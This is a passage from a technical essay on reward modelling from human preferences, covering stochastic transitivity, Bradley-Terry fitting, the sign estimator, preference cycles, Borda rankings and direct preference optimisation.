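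Strong transitivity has another form that is easier to interpret: if A stands above B, then A does at least as well as B against every other response C. This follows from the definition in three cases:

- If C is below both, strong transitivity applied to A, B and C gives p(A,C) ≥ p(B,C).
- If C is above both, applying it to C, A and B gives p(C,B) ≥ p(C,A), which is the same inequality.
- If C is between them, p(A,C) is at least one half and p(B,C) is at most one half.

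*To stay discovered* (2018), a paper on tournaments, proves that the two forms are equivalent. Under strong transitivity, ranking responses by their average probability of winning against the others (the Borda score) gives the same order as majority preference. The weaker conditions don't guarantee this.

I. J. Good had a similar motivation for the product rule. As Hamilton and colleagues describe it, if team j is more likely to beat k than to beat l, any other team i should also be more likely to beat k than to beat l. They call the product rule "perhaps the simplest way" to enforce this, but every strongly transitive model with strict inequalities also does so.

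Estimating the probabilities is one reason to want at least strong transitivity. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) studies how to estimate them under strong transitivity without assuming a particular curve. It notes that no method can guarantee consistent estimates in the worst case under weak or moderate transitivity alone. Under those weaker conditions, knowing the order tells us too little about the size of each probability.

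Papers define "stochastic transitivity" differently. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) calls a set of probabilities stochastically transitive if the majority relation is an order with ties allowed, which is the weak condition. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) uses the strong condition. A report that "stochastic transitivity fails" may therefore mean that there is a cycle, or only that some probability is smaller than the strong condition requires.

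### Random utility does not guarantee an order

Preferences from a random utility model must be transitive if each response's utility is a fixed score r plus independent noise with the same distribution for every response. The difference between two noise terms then has the same distribution for every pair, and this distribution is symmetric around zero because swapping the two terms doesn't change it. A beats B when B's noise minus A's noise is less than r(A) − r(B). If the noise is continuous, so that exact ties have probability zero, the probability that A beats B depends only on the score gap, never falls as the gap grows, and equals one half when the gap is zero. Strong transitivity follows, whatever the shape of the noise distribution. Other random utility models can produce intransitive preferences.

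In economics, however, "random utility" also covers any population of judges who each have their own ranking. Suppose, as in Condorcet's example from 1785, that a third of judges rank the responses ABC, a third BCA, and a third CAB. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. Every judge is consistent, but the population's preferences don't satisfy even weak transitivity.

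We can see which assumption fails by giving each judge's top response a utility of 3, the next 2, and the last 1. Each response then has a utility of 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, so the three distributions are identical. But the utilities aren't independent, since a judge who gives A a 3 always gives B a 2. Independence alone isn't enough to guarantee a single order either. In the earlier example where each of three responses beat the next in a cycle with probability 5/9, the qualities were independent but had different distributions.

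Some kinds of dependence do preserve the order. If the judges' impressions have a joint normal distribution with average values r(A), r(B) and so on, then

p(A,B) = Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / s(A,B))

where s(A,B) is the standard deviation of the difference between the two impressions. The response with the higher average always wins the majority. He and Natenzon point out that s behaves like a distance, so this is a case of their model and moderate transitivity holds.

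This explains the misspelled essay that the Bradley-Terry model handled badly. The clean and misspelled copies share a style, so s is small for that pair, and the clean copy wins 95% of the time even though it is only slightly better. If s is 20 times larger when either copy is compared with the essay in another style, and the clean copy ties with that essay, then the misspelled copy loses to it only 53% of the time. This violates strong transitivity, but the misspelled copy still clearly ranks last.

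An order also doesn't imply that the probabilities could come from a population of judges who each have a ranking. Si gives the example of p(A,B) = p(B,C) = 0.9 and p(A,C) = 0.6, which satisfies weak transitivity. If each judge had a ranking, at most 10% would place B above A and at most 10% would place C above B, so at least 80% would place A above C. But p(A,C) is only 0.6, so some of the choices must come from inconsistent judges, perhaps because A and C are hard to compare.

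Many datasets fit either explanation. Si takes an example from John Clithero's experiment on snacks, in which participants chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over Fruit Snacks 61% of the time. Strong transitivity would require the last figure to be at least 84%. It could be lower because chocolate is hard to compare with fruit, or because participants have different fixed rankings. Fixed rankings give exactly the same figures if 58% of participants rank the snacks KitKat, M&M's, Fruit Snacks; 23% rank them Fruit Snacks, KitKat, M&M's; 16% rank them Fruit Snacks, M&M's, KitKat; and 3% rank them KitKat, Fruit Snacks, M&M's. The majority order is KitKat, M&M's, Fruit Snacks under either explanation.

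### Order, distance and the logistic curve

The Bradley-Terry assumption combines three claims that people often treat as one: the responses have an order, the differences between their scores are meaningful, and the logistic function converts each difference into the probability that one response is preferred to the other. Each later claim requires the earlier ones, but the earlier ones don't imply it.

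Scores of 3, 2 and 1 give the same order as scores of 100, 2 and 1, so an order alone does not determine the distances between scores. Those distances are meaningful if p(A,B) depends only on the difference between the two scores, through the same increasing function for every pair. Ryan (2017), in *Random Binary Choices that Satisfy Stochastic Betweenness*, calls this a Fechner representation. It implies strong transitivity, and the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models are both special cases, as *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) sets out in its hierarchy of models.

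The row with probabilities 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9 doesn't fit the logistic curve, but its probabilities could still depend only on the distances between scores. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 fit the row if a gap of 1 gives 0.6 and a gap of 2 gives 0.9. On the logistic curve, doubling a gap that gives 0.6 gives 0.69 rather than 0.9.

Refuting the distances while keeping strong transitivity takes at least four responses. Suppose the probabilities are as follows:

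- p(A,B) = 0.7, p(B,C) = 0.6 and p(C,D) = 0.6
- p(A,C) = 0.75 and p(B,D) = 0.8
- p(A,D) = 0.9

Every triple satisfies strong transitivity, and the order is A, B, C, D. Since p(A,B) is greater than p(C,D), the score gap between A and B should be larger than the gap between C and D. If we add the gap between B and C to both, the gap between A and C should be larger than the gap between B and D. But p(A,C) is smaller than p(B,D), so no scores fit, whatever increasing curve converts score gaps to probabilities.

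Best-of-N sampling needs only the first claim, while training with a penalty needs both. In *Mind the Gap*, Mohri and Zhong (2026) study when training a model on preference data leads it to rank pairs correctly. Their guarantees don't require the Bradley-Terry model to be true, but their method still gives every response a score. Mohri and Zhong acknowledge that no single score can perfectly capture cyclic preferences.

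Evidence against the Bradley-Terry formula is weak evidence against an order. The product rule is an exact equation, so if it predicts that p(A,C) is 0.69 and the true value is 0.70, enough votes would reject it. But p(A,C) would have to fall below one half to refute the order A, B, C. Even when the majorities put the responses in one order, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to data that violate the formula may rank them differently.

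## Deciding by the sign: preference as classification

To rank responses, we only need to know whether each preference probability is above or below one half. The sign rule chooses A over B when p(A,B) − 1/2 is positive, and B over A when it is negative. Preference learning then becomes a classification problem with two categories, "A preferred" and "B preferred". The rule doesn't involve the logistic curve, so it still makes sense when the Bradley-Terry formula is wrong.

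### The most accurate guess

Suppose p(A,B) = 0.7 and we have to guess which response the next judge will choose. If we always guess A, we are right 70% of the time. If we guess A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, to match the judges, we are right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). In general, the sign rule is right with probability max(p, 1 − p), and no other rule can do better on a single label.

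Averaging over pairs gives a ceiling on accuracy:

ceiling = average of max(p(A,B), 1 − p(A,B))

For three pairs in which the preferred option is chosen with probabilities 0.9, 0.7 and 0.55, the highest expected accuracy in predicting the labels is the average, about 72%. A model with that expected accuracy already makes every decision correctly.

When a model decides a pair the wrong way, its chance of matching the label drops from the larger of p and 1 − p to the smaller, a loss of |2p − 1|. Its shortfall from the ceiling is therefore the sum of |2p − 1| over the pairs it decides wrongly, divided by the total number of pairs. A shortfall of two percentage points could mean that the model is wrong on 2% of pairs, all unanimous, or on 20% of pairs, all with p = 0.55.

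Computing the ceiling requires repeated labels for each pair, but the rate at which judges agree bounds it. The probability that two independent judges agree on a pair is at most the larger of p and 1 − p. The labelers who worked for Ouyang and colleagues agreed 72.6% of the time, so the ceiling for predicting one labeler's choice is at least 72.6%. It is at most 84%, which it would reach if the larger of p and 1 − p were the same for every pair. A reward model with 75% accuracy on such data could therefore be close to the ceiling or well below it.

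Accuracy also does not depend on how confident a model is. A model that gives every majority winner a probability of 0.51 is as accurate as one that gives them all 0.99. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for evaluating reward models, counts a prediction as correct if the preferred response gets the higher reward, which under Bradley-Terry means a predicted probability above one half. It measures calibration separately, by grouping predictions of similar probability and comparing them with how often the preferred response actually won.

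### How many labels a decision takes

In practice we don't know p and have to estimate its sign from labels. The share of n labels that favour A has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). For the majority of labels to be right 95% of the time, p has to be about 1.645 standard deviations from one half, which gives

n ≈ 1.645² · p(1 − p) / (p − 1/2)²

| p(A,B) | Labels needed for the majority to be right 95% of the time |
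|---|---|
| 0.7 | about 15 |
| 0.6 | about 65 |
| 0.55 | about 270 |
| 0.51 | about 6,800 |

If one item in a pair is preferred with probability 0.55, a majority of 100 leaderboard votes would identify it about 84% of the time. A typical reward dataset has one label per pair, which would be right 55% of the time. That is too unreliable to decide each such pair separately, so a model has to combine evidence from many similar pairs, which requires some assumption about how labels relate to the true preferences.

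### Order consistency

Sun and colleagues make a weaker assumption than Bradley-Terry. They assume that every response has a true score and that a label agrees with the true order with probability ξ(Δr), where Δr is the size of the gap between the two true scores. ξ can be any increasing function with values between 1/2 and 1. Annotators may guess when two responses are nearly equal, but they have to be right more often as the gap grows.

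This assumption drops the logistic curve but still requires more than an order. Since ξ is the same for every pair, the probabilities depend only on the distances between scores, as in the Fechner representation. This implies strong stochastic transitivity, so the assumption still rules out the frogs' choices and the prison inmates' judgments of rectangles.

A learned model is order-consistent if its scores put every pair in the same order as the true scores. Nobody observes the true scores, so Sun and colleagues propose maximising agreement with the labels instead. They prove a guarantee that links the two. Suppose the model agrees with the labels with probability at least 1 − δε, where δ is between 0 and 1 and ε is below 0.15. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the score gaps, the model's agreement with the true order at a given gap is at least

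(1 − ε) · ξ² + ε · (1 − ξ)²

If ξ is also at least ε + √(1 − 3ε + ε²) with probability at least 1 − κ, the model agrees with the true order on at least a fraction 1 − 4ε − κ − δ of all pairs.

These conditions are demanding. Since δε is below 0.15, the model must match more than 85% of the labels. A model can match at most 84% of the labels from Ouyang and colleagues' labelers, so no model could meet the condition on data like theirs.

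The guarantee is also weak where it applies. With δ and ε both 0.05, the model must match 99.75% of the labels, and ξ must be at least 0.973 on nearly all pairs. The theorem then guarantees agreement with the true order on only 75% of pairs, minus κ. A simpler argument shows that the model is wrong on at most 0.5% of pairs. The model can't match the labels more often than the labels match the true order, so at most 0.25% of labels are wrong. The model gets a pair wrong only if it fails to match the label, which happens on at most 0.25% of pairs, or if the label is wrong.

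When labels are noisy, a model's shortfall from the ceiling is more informative. A model that reaches the ceiling decides every pair correctly, apart from exact ties, however noisy the labels are. But measuring the shortfall requires knowing the ceiling, and a model can get many close pairs wrong while staying near it.

If labels are more reliable when gaps are larger, their accuracy also depends on which pairs annotators see. In Sun and colleagues' example with normally distributed scores and a logistic ξ, about 67.5% of labels are right when the spread of scores is modest, and 84% are right when the variance is ten times as large. Responses to different prompts tend to differ more in score than two responses to the same prompt. Sun and colleagues prove that comparing across prompts therefore gives more accurate labels on average, provided the scores for each prompt have a symmetric, single-peaked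 distribution and ξ rises more and more slowly as the gap grows. In their simulations, comparing across prompts also gave better reward models, especially when responses to the same prompt were of similar quality.

The simulated annotators had a single scale for all prompts, but people may not. For example, they may have no stable answer when asked whether a good explanation of inflation is better than a mediocre poem.

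### Scoring one response at a time

Sun and colleagues also propose a simpler way to train a reward model. A Bradley-Terry network scores both responses in a pair and subtracts one score from the other, so swapping the responses reverses the prediction. Their alternative splits each comparison into two examples, with the winner labelled 1 and the loser labelled 0. A standard classifier then learns to predict from the prompt and one response whether that response won. The response's score is the logarithm of its predicted odds of winning.

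This score estimates how often a response wins against the opponents it happens to meet. If the opponents are a random selection of the other responses, it ranks responses by their Borda scores. Under Bradley-Terry, this is the right order, because strong transitivity holds. Sun and colleagues prove a related inequality:

log odds of winning ≥ r(A) − C

where C is the logarithm of the opponents' average strength. The inequality alone doesn't establish the order, since a lower bound can be loose for one response and tight for another.

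The classifier can order responses wrongly if they face opponents of different strengths. Suppose A has strength 1 and meets opponents of strength 1/3, while B has strength 3 and meets opponents of strength 9. A wins 75% of its comparisons and B wins 25%, so the classifier scores A higher, although B would beat A three times out of four. Ranking language models by raw win rates has the same flaw.

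Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 training runs. They used six language models (three base models and a fine-tuned version of each) and two public sets of prompts, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. Existing reward models supplied the golden scores, as well as the labels, which included added errors. The researchers trained a Bradley-Terry network, a classifier using the same kind of network, and a classifier built from decision trees. They judged each by the golden score of the response it picked out of 500.

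The classifiers generally picked better responses. With 40,000 comparisons, Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, but the classifiers' performance fell less as the error rate rose. The classifiers did consistently better in runs that held the noise level fixed and varied the number of comparisons from 5,000 to 40,000.

The Bradley-Terry assumption was exactly true in these experiments, because the simulated annotators were right with a probability given by the logistic function of a constant times the score gap. The classifiers' advantage is therefore not evidence against the assumption, and must come from how they handle limited, noisy data. Real annotators may also make errors of a different kind, such as a consistent preference for longer answers, which would mislead both methods.

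### When the majority follows the average

When judges disagree, we have to decide what a true score should represent. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) use the average utility of each response across the population. They assume that each user chooses according to Bradley-Terry with that user's own utilities. The combined probabilities then generally violate the product rule, as in the earlier example of two pooled groups. A single Bradley-Terry model fitted to them can rank responses differently than average utility does.

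Their method relies on symmetry. Let e(A) be the difference between a user's utility for A and the average utility for A. Aouad and colleagues assume that e(A) has the same distribution as −e(A) for every response A, so a user is as likely to be a given amount above the average as below it. They then prove that a majority prefers A to B exactly when A has the higher average utility:

1. Let t be A's average utility minus B's. A user prefers A with a probability given by the logistic function of t + e(A) − e(B).
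2. Let g(t) be the average of this probability over all users, so that p(A,B) = g(t). The logistic function is increasing, so g is too.
3. If t = 0, only the difference e(A) − e(B) is left. If this difference is symmetric around zero, users who lean towards A are exactly balanced by users who lean equally far towards B, and g(0) = 1/2.
4. Since g is increasing, p(A,B) is above one half when t is positive and below one half when t is negative.

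Step 3 requires more than the stated assumption. For example, Condorcet's three groups rank the responses ABC, BCA and CAB. If each group's first, second and third choices have utilities of 3, 2 and 1, every response has an average utility of 2, and the groups deviate from that average symmetrically, by 1, 0 and −1. But A's utility minus B's is 1, −2 and 1 in the three groups, so the differences are not symmetric. If each user chooses according to Bradley-Terry, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.53, despite their equal average utilities.

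The proof works if the deviations are jointly symmetric, meaning that every pattern of deviations across responses is as common as its mirror image. This holds when users' tastes are normally distributed, which is the standard assumption in economic models of varied tastes. Joint symmetry also rules out Condorcet cycles, because the majorities must follow the order of the average utilities. If there is a genuine cycle, then the deviations are not jointly symmetric.

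The sign estimator chooses the scores whose order agrees with the most labels. Bradley-Terry fitting also rewards a larger gap between the winner's and loser's scores, but the sign estimator only counts which score is higher. For utilities that are linear in the features of a response, Aouad and colleagues prove that the estimate's angular error shrinks as the inverse cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes roughly eight times as much data.

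They tested it on simulated users based on interviews with real people. GPT-4o-mini played 200 of these personas and gave the probability that each would prefer one answer to another, for 43,834 pairs of answers. The researchers fitted a utility function to each persona, in the form of a vector of weights on 2,880 features of a response, and treated these functions as the truth. They then drew labels from the personas and tried to recover the average vector.

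With 200,000 comparisons, the angle between the estimated and true average vectors was 63 degrees with Bradley-Terry and 41 degrees with the sign estimator. Bradley-Terry ranked about 12% of pairs differently from the true average utility, and the sign estimator about 8%. If the feature differences pointed equally in all directions, an angle of 63 degrees would mean disagreement on 35% of pairs. Much of the angular error must therefore be in features that rarely decide a comparison. When the researchers increased the variance of users' utilities twelvefold, disagreement was 18% for Bradley-Terry and 11% for the sign estimator.

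The personas' utilities didn't satisfy the symmetry assumption, which suggests that the method tolerates some asymmetry. But every simulated user was noisy in exactly the way Bradley-Terry describes, and a language model supplied their opinions. The simulation doesn't show how much real annotators vary, or in what way.

Strong asymmetry can defeat the sign rule completely. Aouad and colleagues describe a population in which most people slightly prefer a new option to the existing one and a minority strongly dislikes it. Suppose 70% gain 1 unit of utility from the new option and 30% lose 3. The average change is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so the population is worse off. The probability of choosing the new option is

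p = 0.7 × 0.73 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.53

Aouad and colleagues use this kind of example to argue against Bradley-Terry fitting, but the sign rule makes the same choice. The deviations from the average are +1.2 for 70% of people and −2.8 for 30%, which is far from symmetric. However large the minority's loss became, p would stay above 0.51.

No other method could do better with these votes alone, because a population in which everyone gained 0.1 would also choose the new option 53% of the time. The sign rule works here if the goal is to predict the next vote or follow the majority, but not if the goal is to maximise average utility. For that, a developer would need to learn how strongly people feel, for example by asking them directly.

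### When the signs form a cycle

A model that gives each response a score cannot produce a cycle. A free pairwise classifier reads both responses together and outputs a preference without scoring either one, so it can produce one by choosing A over B, B over C and C over A.

If judges' preferences really are cyclic, the free classifier is more accurate. Suppose p(A,B), p(B,C) and p(C,A) are all 0.6. The free classifier can follow all three majorities and be right 60% of the time. Any order must reverse at least one of them, so the best order is right with an average probability of (0.6 + 0.6 + 0.4)/3, or 53%. But this advantage is limited to predicting labels, since the free classifier's predictions don't determine which of the three responses to show a user.

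Cycles also make it hard to find the best order. An order loses |2p − 1| in accuracy for each majority it reverses, so the best order has the smallest total loss. Without cycles, some order reverses no majorities, and we can find it by counting how many others each response beats. With cycles, we have to choose which majorities to reverse, and each choice can affect which others we need to reverse.

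Take four responses with p(A,B) = 0.65, p(C,A) = p(D,A) = 0.6, and p(B,C) = p(B,D) = p(C,D) = 0.7. A, B and C form a cycle, and so do A, B and D. Breaking each cycle at its weakest preference means ranking A above both C and D, which lowers the probability of predicting the preferred response by 0.2 for each of those two pairs, or 0.4 in total. Ranking B above A instead breaks both cycles and lowers that probability by 0.3 for one pair, so the best order is B, C, D, A. In a large table, each pair may belong to hundreds of overlapping cycles.

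Computer scientists call this the minimum feedback arc set problem. It is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time, and most experts believe none exists. Ten responses have 3.6 million possible orders, and twenty have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸.

Small cases are still manageable. A program can build the order one response at a time and store the best arrangement of each subset, and twenty responses have only about a million subsets. If there are no ties, the program only needs to search within groups of responses connected by cycles, because the majorities already put the groups in order. A table with a few small cycles is therefore easy to handle, even if it has hundreds of responses.

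The sign estimator can also be hard to fit when there are no cycles, because its scores must depend on the features of a response in a particular way, such as a weighted sum. Aouad and colleagues note that minimising the number of disagreements with the labels is NP-hard in general for this kind of problem. In their experiments, they replaced the sign with a smooth S-shaped curve and made it steeper as training went on. This is practical, but it may not find the best scores.

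### Smooth losses in place of counted errors

Training a neural network requires a quantity that changes smoothly with its scores, and the number of wrongly ordered pairs doesn't. Developers therefore minimise a surrogate loss. For Bradley-Terry, the loss on each comparison is

log(1 + e^(−(r(winner) − r(loser))))

A surrogate loss is consistent if minimising its average also minimises the number of wrong decisions. The logistic loss is consistent for a free pairwise classifier with enough data, because the best prediction for each pair is its true log odds, which have the right sign.

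A model that outputs scores can't choose its prediction for each pair separately. The logistic loss is convex in the scores, so it can be minimised efficiently. If minimising such a loss always gave the best order, it would also solve the feedback arc set problem efficiently. That problem is NP-hard, so unless NP-hard problems can be solved efficiently, no efficiently minimised loss can be consistent for every table of preferences. Mohri and Zhong cite a 2010 paper by Duchi, Mackey and Jordan among earlier work that found consistency in ranking hard to achieve without strong assumptions.

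Mohri and Zhong add an objection that applies even without cycles. A neural network can't give very different scores to nearly identical responses. They consider classes of models in which, for any small number, the scores of some pair of responses differ by less than that number in every model of the class. For such classes, they prove that getting close to the lowest possible surrogate loss guarantees nothing about the number of wrong decisions in the worst case.

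Their proof uses a dataset with a single pair, in which judges always prefer the same response. Suppose no model in the class can separate the two scores by more than 0.01. A model that gives every response a score of zero has a loss of log 2, or 0.693, and the best model in the class has a loss of 0.688. Although the losses are almost the same, the best model ranks the pair correctly, while the zero model ties the two responses, which can count as an error.

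This result concerns the worst possible dataset, and Mohri and Zhong overstate it in their abstract when they claim that minimising the surrogate loss to zero can leave the ranking error arbitrarily high. Every wrongly ordered pair has a logistic loss of at least 0.693, so if the average loss is 0.01, at most 1.5% of pairs can be in the wrong order. The theorem is about models whose loss is close to the lowest that the class can achieve, which may still be high. Mohri and Zhong also prove that the problem disappears for a finite dataset with consistent, noise-free labels if the model can order every pair correctly and scale up its scores without limit.

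They remedy this by requiring a margin. The modified loss subtracts a number γ from the score difference, so the penalty is noticeable unless the winner's score exceeds the loser's by at least about γ. They prove a new bound on the excess of wrong decisions: the excess surrogate loss divided by a constant, plus a term for how far the model falls short of the margin.

With noisy labels, the extra term can make the bound useless. For a convex loss, this term is at least the smaller of p and 1 − p, averaged over the pairs. If every pair has p = 0.6, the term is at least 0.4, but deciding every pair wrongly would lower accuracy by only 0.2. The bound guarantees nothing when all the probabilities are between one third and two thirds, where the sign is hardest to determine.

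Margins may still help in practice. Mohri and Zhong tested a version that requires a smaller margin when two responses are similar in meaning. They compared it with direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on the logistic loss without a separate reward model. On UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, their version ordered 79.0% of the more dissimilar pairs correctly, compared with 76.6% for direct preference optimisation. Of the 20% of pairs they classed as most ambiguous, their version ordered 70% correctly, compared with 59%.

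## What the fitted scores mean when the assumption is false

A Bradley-Terry fit chooses the scores that minimize the total logistic loss over all the comparisons, and it returns an order even when the preferences are cyclic. If no true scores exist, the fitted scores depend both on the preferences and on which pairs the judges compared.

### The closest Bradley-Terry table

Let q(A,B) be the probability that the scores predict, which is the logistic function of r(A) − r(B). Over many comparisons of A with B, the average loss is

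−p(A,B) · log q(A,B) − (1 − p(A,B)) · log(1 − q(A,B))

Part of this loss remains even if q equals p, because the labels themselves are unpredictable. The rest is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

D(p,q) = p · log(p/q) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

D is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. Pukdee and colleagues prove that fitting minimises the average of D over all pairs, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The fitted probabilities are therefore the Bradley-Terry table closest to the true one by this average, which leaves out pairs that judges never compare.

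Lopsided pairs also have a large influence. If the model predicts a tie, D is 0.0002 for a pair with p = 0.51 and 0.64 for a pair with p = 0.99, more than 3,000 times as much. The fit can put a close pair in the wrong order if that makes the prediction for a lopsided pair more accurate, because the wrong order raises D for the close pair only slightly.

Pukdee and colleagues checked the result on simulated preferences among 16 items. They altered a Bradley-Terry table so that no scores could reproduce it exactly, but kept the original as the closest Bradley-Terry table. After about 131,000 comparisons, networks trained on the original and altered tables both came close to the same scores. The average error in the predicted probabilities was 2.8 percentage points for the original table and 6.6 for the altered one. More comparisons would reduce the sampling error in both, but some error would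 remain for the altered table because no scores fit it exactly.

### Win totals and the Borda order

Let n(A,B) be the number of times judges compare A with B. Raising r(A) slightly changes the expected loss on those comparisons at the rate n(A,B) · (q(A,B) − p(A,B)). At the minimum, these rates must add up to zero over all of A's opponents, so

Σ n(A,B) · q(A,B) = Σ n(A,B) · p(A,B)

With the fitted scores, each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If judges compare every pair equally often, dividing a response's wins by the number of comparisons per pair gives its Borda score (its average win rate against the other responses) multiplied by the number of its opponents.

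If r(A) > r(B), then q(A,C) > q(B,C) for every other response C, and q(A,B) > q(B,A). A therefore has more predicted wins than B and a higher Borda score. The fit ranks responses by their Borda scores, whether or not the Bradley-Terry assumption is true.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove this for unlimited data on uniformly random pairs, with no restriction on the responses' scores. They add a small penalty on the squared scores so that a best fit exists. The penalty doesn't affect the argument, because it adds a term to the left-hand side that also increases with r(A).

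Under strong stochastic transitivity, where the Borda and majority orders agree, equally frequent comparisons therefore give the correct order even if the logistic curve is wrong. Without strong transitivity, it can contradict a majority order that has no cycles. For example:

| Pair | True probability | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| A over C | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| B over C | 0.99 | 0.81 |

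A majority prefers A to each of the others, which makes A the Condorcet winner, and the majority order is A, B, C. But the Borda scores are 0.51 for A, 0.74 for B and 0.25 for C, so the fit ranks B first. The three divergences add up to 0.30 for the fit, compared with 0.38 for the closest table that doesn't put B above A.

These preferences could come from judges who are each consistent. Suppose 50% rank the responses ABC, 49% rank them BCA, and 1% rank them ACB. Then 51% of the judges put A first and 49% put it last, while 99% put B first or second. B is arguably the better response to show to everyone. But if the aim is to follow the majority, A is the right choice, and the sign estimator of Aouad and colleagues would put it first. The orders A, B, C and B, A, C predict labels about equally well, with accuracies of 67% and 66%.

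*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) has a similar example with five people and three colours. Three people rank them blue, red, green, and two rank them red, green, blue. Red wins 7 of the individual comparisons, blue 6 and green 2, so the Borda order puts red first although blue is most people's favourite. Borda scoring also gives the blue supporters a reason to lie. If all three claimed to prefer green to red, blue would come first with 6 wins, ahead of green with 5 and red with 4. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda scoring has this weakness generally.

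In a cycle where p(A,B), p(B,C) and p(C,A) are all 0.6, each response wins half of its comparisons, so all three fitted scores are equal. The scores would be the same if judges were indifferent among the three responses, or if all three probabilities were 0.99. With a finite number of labels, the win totals usually differ a little by chance, and the software reports an order that reflects only this noise.

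An uneven cycle gives an order, but that order may contradict more majorities than necessary. If p(A,B) and p(B,C) are both 0.6 and p(C,A) is 0.9, the Borda order is C, B, A, which contradicts two of the three majorities, while C, A, B contradicts only one.

### Which pairs the judges compared

The fitted ranking can change with how often judges compare each pair, even when their preferences stay the same. Suppose that judges in the 0.51 example compare A with B more often than they compare either with C. A still wins 51% of its comparisons. B wins 74% when all pairs are equally common, but its share falls as more of its comparisons are against A. When the A-B pair is 24 times as common as each of the other two pairs, A and B have the same fitted score. Above that ratio, A ranks first.

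This can happen without anyone choosing to collect unusual data. If a language model writes both responses in each pair independently, the fit ranks responses by their probability of beating a random response from that model. In the example, A comes first if the model writes C less than about 2% of the time, and B comes first otherwise. Changing the model's sampling settings could therefore reverse the order of A and B.

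Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, stress that unlimited data doesn't solve this problem. In their example, half the users have scores of 6, 1 and 4 for A, B and C, and the other half have scores of 3, 9 and 4. Each user's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, and B has the highest average score. When A and B are equally common among the sampled responses, the fitted scores rank B first if C makes up 2% of the sample, but A first if C makes up 4%.

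They also used a Pew survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle as their next purchase, with four options from A (very likely) to D (not at all likely). From the answers, they estimated how strongly Republicans, Democrats and people who chose neither party favoured each option. With the options sampled equally, the Borda order put C first, although it was the second or third choice of each group. Shifting a fifth of the sampling weight changed which option came first. Nobody in the survey compared two options directly, so the pairwise probabilities come from a model. The example shows that ordinary divisions of opinion can produce these reversals, but it is weaker evidence that they occur in preference datasets.

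Strong transitivity ensures that the fitted scores keep the majority order only if the responses are compared with similar opponents. In the earlier example, four responses had probabilities that were strongly transitive but fitted no score distances. If p(C,D) is lowered from 0.6 to 0.51, strong transitivity still holds and the majority order is still A, B, C, D. If judges then compare only three pairs, with p(A,C) = 0.75, p(C,D) = 0.51 and p(B,D) = 0.8, the comparisons form no loop, so some scores fit these probabilities exactly. Those scores make A 3.1 times as strong as D (3 × 1.04) and B 4 times as strong as D, which puts B above A even though 70% of judges would choose A over B in a direct comparison.

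Missing pairs can hide a cycle in the same way. If the data from the cycle of 0.6s omit the comparison of C with A, the fit is exact and gives the order A, B, C. If they omit the comparison of A with B instead, the fit gives B, C, A. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also uses a Condorcet cycle to show that the best response according to the fitted reward depends on which comparisons the dataset contains.

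### When preferences are nearly certain

If every judge prefers A to B, the loss on that pair is log(1 + e^(−gap)), where the gap is r(A) − r(B). The loss is 0.31 for a gap of 1, 0.0067 for a gap of 5 and 0.000045 for a gap of 10. The loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so no gap minimizes it, and the scores move further apart for as long as training continues.

The scores also grow without limit whenever the responses can be split into two groups and no member of the lower group beats a member of the upper one, because raising all the scores in the upper group always reduces the loss. One unanimous pair isn't always enough to cause this. In the colour example everyone prefers red to green, but the scores stay finite because green sometimes beats blue and blue sometimes beats red.

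In a reward dataset with one label per pair, every pair looks unanimous, even if judges would split 60 to 40. The network's limits, a penalty on large scores, or stopping training early must then keep the gaps between scores finite, so the sizes of those gaps partly reflect these choices.

The problem is more serious in direct preference optimisation, which has no separate reward model. The score of a response is β · log(π/π₀), where π is the probability that the trained model produces it, π₀ is the probability that the starting model does, and β is meant to control how far the trained model can drift from the starting model. If the gap between two scores is infinite, the trained model never produces the losing response, whatever the value of β.

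Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, describe a remedy that Azar and colleagues proposed in 2023, called identity preference optimisation. It replaces the logistic loss with (gap − 1)², where the gap is the winner's score minus the loser's. Averaged over judges, the loss on a pair is

p · (gap − 1)² + (1 − p) · (gap + 1)²

where the gap is now r(A) − r(B) and p is p(A,B). The minimum is at a gap of 2p − 1. A unanimous preference therefore has a gap of 1, and a preference of 0.99 has a gap of 0.98. With the logistic loss, these gaps would be infinite and 4.6. Since β multiplies the logarithm in the score, a gap of 1 changes the relative probability of the two responses by a factor of e^(1/β), which is 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. β therefore controls the drift again.

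The remedy limits the gaps but doesn't restore the majority order. If judges compare all pairs equally often, the scores that minimise the squared loss are a linear function of the Borda scores. In the 0.51 example, A scores 0.01, B 0.32 and C −0.33, so B still comes first. Shirali and colleagues also observe that identity preference optimisation uses the Borda score as its objective.

### Unanimity and majorities

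When judges disagree because they want different things, a fitted reward model is in effect a voting rule. Social choice theorists, who study such rules, assess them by axioms. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, apply two of these to reward models:

- Pareto optimality: if every judge prefers A to B, A must rank above B.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if the majorities form an order and the model can represent it, the model must return that order.

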